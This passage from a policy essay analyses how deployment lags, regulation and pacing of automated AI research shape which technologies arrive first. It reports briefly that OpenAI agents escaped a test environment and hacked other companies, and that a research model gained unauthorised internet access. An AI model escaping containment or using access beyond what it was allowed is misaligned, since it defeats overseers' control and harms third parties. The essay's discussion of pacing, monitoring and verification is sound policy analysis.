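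That condition has since moved into the main text. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation to study both AI's self-improvement and the bottlenecks to its effects. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They criticise people who identify a bottleneck, such as clinical trials, and go no further. They want to know whether drug testing could be faster, for example by doing more of it on computers.

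This is a better position than assuming that deployment must be slow. If institutions can shorten the lag between invention and deployment, they partly control how long it is, but a lag that people rely on for protection may then not last.

### Factories that build factories

The strongest challenge to the historical comparison is an industrial explosion, in which physical production would grow rapidly once machines could build more machines without human labour. Today, building many more factories would achieve little because there would be nobody to work in them. Robots that could do the work would remove that limit. Forethought expects growth to start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable robots, and then to accelerate.

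In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the fastest rate at which an economy like America's could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. The estimate applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to American government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and to companion tables of each industry's buildings and equipment. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

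In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases: AI directing human workers, then autonomous machines reproducing themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing. They also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. The last column below assumes that each rate stays constant, though in reality it would change.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
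|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, nearly all output reinvested | About 1 year | 10 years |
| 2017 methods, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 17 years |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years | Up to 20 years |
| Weekly doubling | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Binder's estimate requires AI that can do any human job, including controlling a robot, at a competitive cost, but no new science. Robots look affordable, since a $30,000 machine working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran out of workers.

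The yearly doubling figure assumes an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because machine tools and robots are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. The weekly figure has much weaker support. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself in a year, let alone a week, and the fastest doubling probably depends on the assemblers whose own arrival is in question.

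Binder thinks slow diffusion would only delay an explosion, and that a few years' delay is a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an explosion happens. It is wrong for the order of technologies, because a few years may be longer than the interval between one invention and the next.

Fast growth also weakens the comparison with electricity. Early electrification was slow partly because factories built for steam had years of use left in them. If industry doubles every year, then after three years seven-eighths of all capacity is less than three years old, and its builders can design it around robots. Converting the old factories would hardly matter. Technologies that depend on hospitals, courts or voters would still be slow to deploy, because these do not grow as fast as industry. An industrial explosion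 would therefore make production the fastest of the later stages and leave approval and adoption as the main stages where choices remain.

### Holding back and hurrying

An approval agency can influence the order in which technologies arrive by choosing what to review first. Suppose AI research produces 500 applications at once, and an agency can review 50 a year. If it reviews them in random order, the average application waits about five years. If 30 of them are for protective technologies and the agency reviews those first, it finishes them in about seven months, and the other 470 wait less than four months longer on average. Someone has to decide which applications count as protective.

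Procurement can shorten the stages before and after approval. During the Covid pandemic, the American government paid for vaccine doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could start production earlier. If a vaccine had failed its trial, its doses would have been worthless. The government risked money to save time, which is a different choice from accepting weaker evidence that a vaccine is safe.

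Liability can limit how a tool is used even when no official has to approve it. In an American survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from letting a chatbot decide. But if courts blame doctors for following bad advice from AI and never for ignoring good advice, liability will delay the adoption of useful tools for longer than safety requires.

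Export controls can also delay the wrong technology. In the 1990s, the American government treated encryption mainly as a threat, although it is a protective technology. The government restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read private messages, and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and digital security.

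Kapoor and Narayanan think such controls gain little time when applied to AI models. They estimate that publicly available models lag the leading ones by a few months at most. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government did temporarily control exports of the model because of its hacking abilities. A few months may be enough to fix the security flaws in a web browser, but keeping such abilities from the public for years would require restrictions on open models and perhaps a licence for every release.

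Kapoor and Narayanan call a government's intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer policies that make society more resilient. Their test is useful, but acting on a prediction is sometimes the only option. Regulators can take a drug off the market after it proves faulty, and they imposed new automatic trading halts after a stock market crash in 2010. But nobody could recall a robot that was already copying itself in the wild, so a government would have to act before its release.

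Some delays between invention and deployment happen without anyone choosing them. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. An institution that cannot modernise itself in decades is failing to adopt technology rather than wisely holding it back, and it probably won't be able to hurry when it needs to.

### Self-driving cars

Both physical limits and people's choices can slow deployment, as the development of self-driving cars shows. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with AlphaZero, an AI system that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, because a better car can drive in more places and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, since a car that fails on a public road can kill somebody. In *Does AI Progress Have a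 Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and how people may not want to be the test subjects.

A fixed number of self-driving cars can collect safety data only so fast, but regulators decide how many cars may drive. Suppose a company wants to go from 10 cars to a million and reviews its safety record once a year. If regulators let the fleet grow tenfold after each good year, it reaches a million in 5 years. If they let it only double, it takes 17. The technology is the same in both cases, so 12 years of the delay come from the regulators' choice.

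The slower schedule also exposes fewer people to faults that show up only in large fleets. Suppose a dangerous fault becomes noticeable only when more than 1,000 cars are on the road. A fleet that doubles each year has 1,280 cars when the fault appears, and a fleet that grows tenfold has 10,000, so nearly eight times as many passengers are exposed. But delay can also lead to deaths. In a country with 30,000 road deaths a year, half of which self-driving cars would prevent if everyone used them, each year's delay in reaching universal use would mean 15,000 more deaths. A sensible regulator would start with small steps and make them larger as evidence accumulates.

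In the United States, several federal, state and local agencies set standards for self-driving cars, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost a licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped companies succeed. A handful of companies is too few to prove this, and Waymo may also have had better technology, but the case at least shows that regulators can restrain a race to deploy a product without banning it.

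By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were using self-driving cars as an example of resistance to a technology that is already safer than human drivers. Part of the delay in deploying them apparently no longer has a safety justification.

Cars are an unusually easy case, though. They are large, they use public roads, and their makers want millions of paying customers, so a company could not profit from building one in secret.

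### When a prototype is enough

The argument that diffusion takes decades applies to technologies that people want to sell or use openly. In the May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge its main limit, which is that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their original essay also leaves out military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. These exceptions are big because much of the older debate about order concerned weapons.

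Among the technologies in that debate, brain emulations used as workers would be easy to restrain, because they would need huge amounts of computing power and employers would want contracts that courts would enforce. Putting a nanofactory in every home would require approval and customers, but a state could use a single nanofactory in secret to make weapons. A robot that copies itself in the wild needs no separate production stage, because the prototype makes the copies. A contagious virus also spreads without a factory, buyer or permit, since infected people pass it on.

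Rules that slow all deployment equally would therefore barely affect the worst uses while delaying protection against them. For dangers of this kind, governments have to control materials, equipment and custom DNA before the prototype exists. After that, their best remaining option is to speed up the approval of protective technologies. Controls on materials will work best where there is a bottleneck like the uranium in nuclear weapons.

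Competition between states also shortens the remaining lags. If two countries grow by 3% a year and one starts five years later, its rival stays 16% larger. If output doubles every year, the same delay leaves the rival 32 times larger. Binder expects that somebody would be tempted into going ahead, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would soon produce more weapons, as well as more houses, than its neighbours. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage, and whether a country could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one. An authoritarian state could presumably overrule objections to new power plants and mines that would take a democracy years to settle.

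The pressure would be weakest near the start. A country needs machine tools, chips and robots to build its first automated factories. These will be scarce for a few years, so the countries that make them could still refuse to sell. Once a country can make all of them itself, export controls will have little effect on it.

Governments might also become less answerable for what they choose to deploy. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation would end this dependence, as oil wealth already has in some countries. Regulators and courts might still be able to delay a technology, but in the interests of fewer people.

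Rival countries can delay together without either falling behind if each can verify that the other is delaying. Verification should be easier for an industrial explosion than for a biological weapon, because new mines, power plants and factories show up in satellite images and a small laboratory does not.

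## Does governing the order of technologies become governing AI research?

Controls on deployment act on technologies that already exist. If automated researchers do most of the inventing, governments could intervene earlier, by controlling the research itself. Nearly all later technologies would come from that single research process, so whoever controlled its speed, its direction and access to it would also control the order in which those technologies arrived. Slowing AI research would delay assemblers, brain emulations and new kinds of pathogen together. Moving compute between fields would change which technology came next, and restricting access to the best models would determine who could develop any of them.

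Governing AI research would also avoid a problem with Bostrom's approach, which requires somebody to identify each dangerous technology in advance and control it separately. Negotiating a treaty for each one could take years, and a century of progress in a decade would probably include dangers nobody has imagined. Rules for AI research would cover those too, and would apply to a few companies with enormous data centres, which are easier to find than every laboratory in the world.

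### What AI policy does not reach

Changing only the speed of AI research is a weak way to change the order in which technologies arrive. If two technologies depend entirely on AI research, halving its speed doubles the wait for both and leaves their order unchanged. A slowdown can reorder only technologies that depend on AI research to different degrees, and the new order may be worse. Suppose attackers can make a dangerous virus in two years with models they have already downloaded, while a new antiviral drug needs 18 months of work by AI that is still improving. If a one-year pause delays the drug by a year, the drug arrives six months after the virus instead of six months before.

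Biological, nuclear and space policies act on materials such as custom DNA and uranium, on people such as virologists, and on places such as laboratories and launch sites. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on AI research but still recommend measures of this kind: compulsory DNA screening, reserves of respirators and $80 million a year for a national system to detect new pathogens. They expect AI to speed up attackers more than defenders, who depend more on factories and infrastructure. Slower AI research would leave more time to build stockpiles, but it would not replace the work of building them.

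The thesis is therefore mostly right about technologies that still need a lot of invention, such as general assemblers, but mostly wrong about weapons based on known pathogens. Existing models already seem to help some people with such weapons, and nobody can recall downloaded models.

### The 2026 call for pacing

Pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI research, became a prominent policy idea in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked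 the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to change speed, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The IFP report examines three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. The first has the most evidence. A simple METR forecast projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested 2028 for full automation. The other two rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP takes seriously enough to recommend preparation.

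Experts disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how much automation would speed up AI progress. Anthropic's measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend if data run short, or if skills that models learn on easily checked problems do not carry over to messier ones. IFP suggests that the two camps could agree on limits that apply only during an explosion. People who expect no explosion would give up little by accepting them.

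IFP's version of pacing would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety research, protection for society or useful applications of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

OpenAI has already stopped some of its work at least twice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the July break-in had forced it to pause training. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes that pause and a new system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So stopping is technically feasible, and a company will do it to fix a specific failure. But an 11-day pause is weak evidence of whether the company would stop for a year while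 its competitors carried on.

### Spending a lead on caution

In a 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested three ways to make an intelligence explosion less abrupt. A leading country could build a secure lead and use it to proceed more cautiously, regulation could lower the explosion's peak speed, or the explosion could start earlier, which would leave less room for a sudden jump.

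A lead gives developers time to slow down only if they are willing to let the lead shrink. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones by about eight months. If American developers worked at half speed and everyone else kept their current pace, that lead would last 16 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If this cut Chinese progress to three-quarters of its current speed, the lead would last 32 months.

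Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is its ninefold lead in compute, not its few months' lead in research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast. That implies that research speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.5, lower than the 0.75 in Forethought's growth model. At the lower exponent, halving a lab's research compute would slow its research by about 29% instead of 41%.

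Parrack also considers what happens if China spends half its compute on research. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, America can match that research with 0.5 units and have 8.5 left for everything else. China has 0.5 left, so America can deploy 17 times as much AI. If three competing American labs each match the Chinese effort, the advantage falls only to 15 times.

The calculation suggests that the United States could slow down and still stay ahead of China, but a lab that slows down alone would fall behind its American competitors long before Chinese ones. Parrack also warns that the lead means little if China can steal the models, and American labs are not on course to protect them from a determined government. Using the lead to slow down therefore requires better security and an agreement or law that binds all the American labs.

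### Lowering the peak speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples of regulation are compulsory testing before a model's release and rights for AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. They expect such rules to need international agreement. Testing before release has another weakness, which is that a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project proposes rules that apply to the research itself:

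| Option | Suggested rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving customers | Companies can save up data and ideas for later |
| Compute shares | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Auditors must check how companies use their compute |
| Older models only | Companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must recognise AI research |
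| Risk limit | Each company stays below a set risk, such as 1% a month | Risk estimates are subjective |

The compute shares leave 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research accidentally contributes the equivalent of another 5%, for an effective share of 10%. If a company had been using half its compute to make AI more capable, that research would run at about 30% of its old speed with Forethought's exponent, or 45% with Parrack's. Nobody has to decide what counts as safety in the published safety research, because a company that used this compute to improve its products would have to share the results with its competitors.

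The rule about older models restricts researchers most when progress is fastest. If AI ability doubles every nine months, they have to work with models half as capable as the best, and if it doubles every three months, an eighth as capable. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen therefore have the least reason to object to the rule. The public would also probably get a new model before the company that built it could use it to automate research.

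The risk limit is the most flexible option, because it rewards companies for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. But 1% a month is high compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. If pacing stretched the period to 36 months at the same monthly limit, the chance would be 66%. The limit has to fall as the period gets longer, or pacing could increase the total risk.

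Extra time is more valuable late in the explosion because the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with alignment and government. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly recommends moving slowly through the critical ranges of capability and adjusting the rules as evidence comes in. However, the AI Futures Project expects a fixed compute share to add most of the extra time early, while models are still relatively weak.

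### Starting earlier

The third way is to improve algorithms faster now, which sounds backwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that software would then have less room to improve when the explosion began, so the feedback loop would reach hardware limits sooner. People would also have good AI advice for longer before they faced the hardest challenges.

A made-up model shows when this would work. Suppose hardware doubles AI capability twice a year, and better software can double it at most 12 times in total. Automated researchers arrive after 10 doublings from hardware and software combined, and they then add one software doubling a month until software reaches its limit. Before they arrive, people add one software doubling a year in the normal case and three a year in the earlier start.

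| | Normal start | Earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers arrive | Month 40 | Month 24 |
| Software reaches its limit | Month 49 | Month 30 |
| Rise in capability between those dates | 1,100-fold | 128-fold |
| Capability reaches 15 doublings | Month 44 | Month 28 |
| Capability reaches 19 doublings | Month 48 | Month 42 |

The earlier start makes the sudden jump much smaller. If serious danger begins at 19 doublings, people have 18 months to use automated researchers before it arrives, instead of about 8. The danger also comes six months sooner, but this may be a good trade. If danger begins at 15 doublings, people have about four months either way, so they lose 16 months of preparation without gaining any time with automated researchers. An earlier start helps only if better software can't reach the most dangerous capabilities on the hardware of the time, and nobody knows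 whether it can.

Developers may also be unable to advance algorithms separately from hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. If that is right, faster algorithmic progress requires more hardware, which removes much of the benefit. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion from software alone, so there would be none to spread over a longer period.

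Some of this early acceleration may already have happened. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in a measure of OpenAI's models. Speeding up further now would be hard to justify, because companies already struggle to control the models they have and because a published algorithm, unlike a lead or a regulation, can't be taken back.

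Unused improvements can also cause trouble after a pause. If companies keep finding better algorithms or buying chips during the pause, progress can jump when the restriction ends, which researchers call an overhang. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can catch up with where it would have been. If companies catch up within three months of a year-long pause ending, they make 15 months of progress in those three months, which is five times the normal speed. Lifting the restriction gradually would avoid this. Larsen and colleagues point out that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents.

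### What would a speed limit measure?

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits" and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) predicts further transformative capabilities as log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

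Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77, so the second looks much better. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could solve this with a shared set of test texts. They worry more about cheating, since a very capable model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it.

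In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December by publishing its loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

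Other measures track how far AI has taken over the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. IFP, building on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and others, wants companies to publish more, including changes in research staff, how often people review AI's work, and the gap between internal and public models.

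The share of research done by AI is easy to understand but can mislead people about how much faster research has become. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating 50% automation of machine-learning researchers' work as the agreed start of the intelligence explosion. The work left for people limits the speedup, so research at that point would be at most twice as fast. Going from 98% to 99% automation would raise the maximum speedup from 50 times to 100. Reporting how much work is left for people would therefore be more useful.

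Outsiders also need to be able to check the numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This is a problem for pacing, since detailed proof of how fast a company is moving may help its rivals move faster.

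### Verification, benefits and power

Countries would need stronger proof than companies do, because each would fear that the other was secretly continuing. IFP describes several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. Inspectors could infer the type of work from metered power use, secure features in the chips could confirm what the chips were running, or a trusted AI could inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the work. If 5% of a data centre's jobs break the rules, repeating 60 randomly chosen jobs gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation.

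None of this would find a data centre that a country had hidden. For that, IFP looks to satellites, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales, much as governments track nuclear material. It also points to Project Vela, an American programme to verify Soviet compliance with the nuclear test ban of 1963. But verification for AI is immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. Without better tools, countries might have to enforce pacing by shutting down whole data centres, which would amount to a pause.

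Pacing also delays benefits. To offset this, IFP proposes moving the freed compute into applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. This could bring forward treatments that existing AI is good enough to help develop. Cures that need more capable AI would still come later, and some patients would die waiting. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, which nobody can measure well.

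Finally, whoever controls the pace gains power. A company that keeps its best models for internal use could become far more capable than everyone else, and a government could use the rules against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks compute shares are safer in this respect because they apply to all leading companies equally, whereas officials could manipulate a judgement about one company's risk. If AI research determines the order of later technologies, the people who control it would also decide which technologies everyone else gets and when. Dividing that control between several institutions would make it harder to abuse, but would also slow decisions.

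### Which laws reach research inside companies?

The strongest US legal measures have applied to models that companies have released or are about to release. The export controls on Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Neither measure stopped the companies from using such models in their own research.

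| Measure | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5; delay of GPT-5.6 | Public access to models |
| Export controls on AI chips | Hardware for research abroad |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans that cover internal models; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans that cover internal models |
| Companies' agreements with outside evaluators | Internal research, on terms the company accepts |

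The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research, and IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover cases where an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research.

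These measures would give governments more information about the pace without limiting it. Amodei wants Congress to add a limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation, which include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei would let states pass stronger rules, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with the law. No treaty limits the pace of AI research.

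Even laws that cover what companies do internally may miss important models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, a fixed threshold will cover fewer of the models that could automate research.
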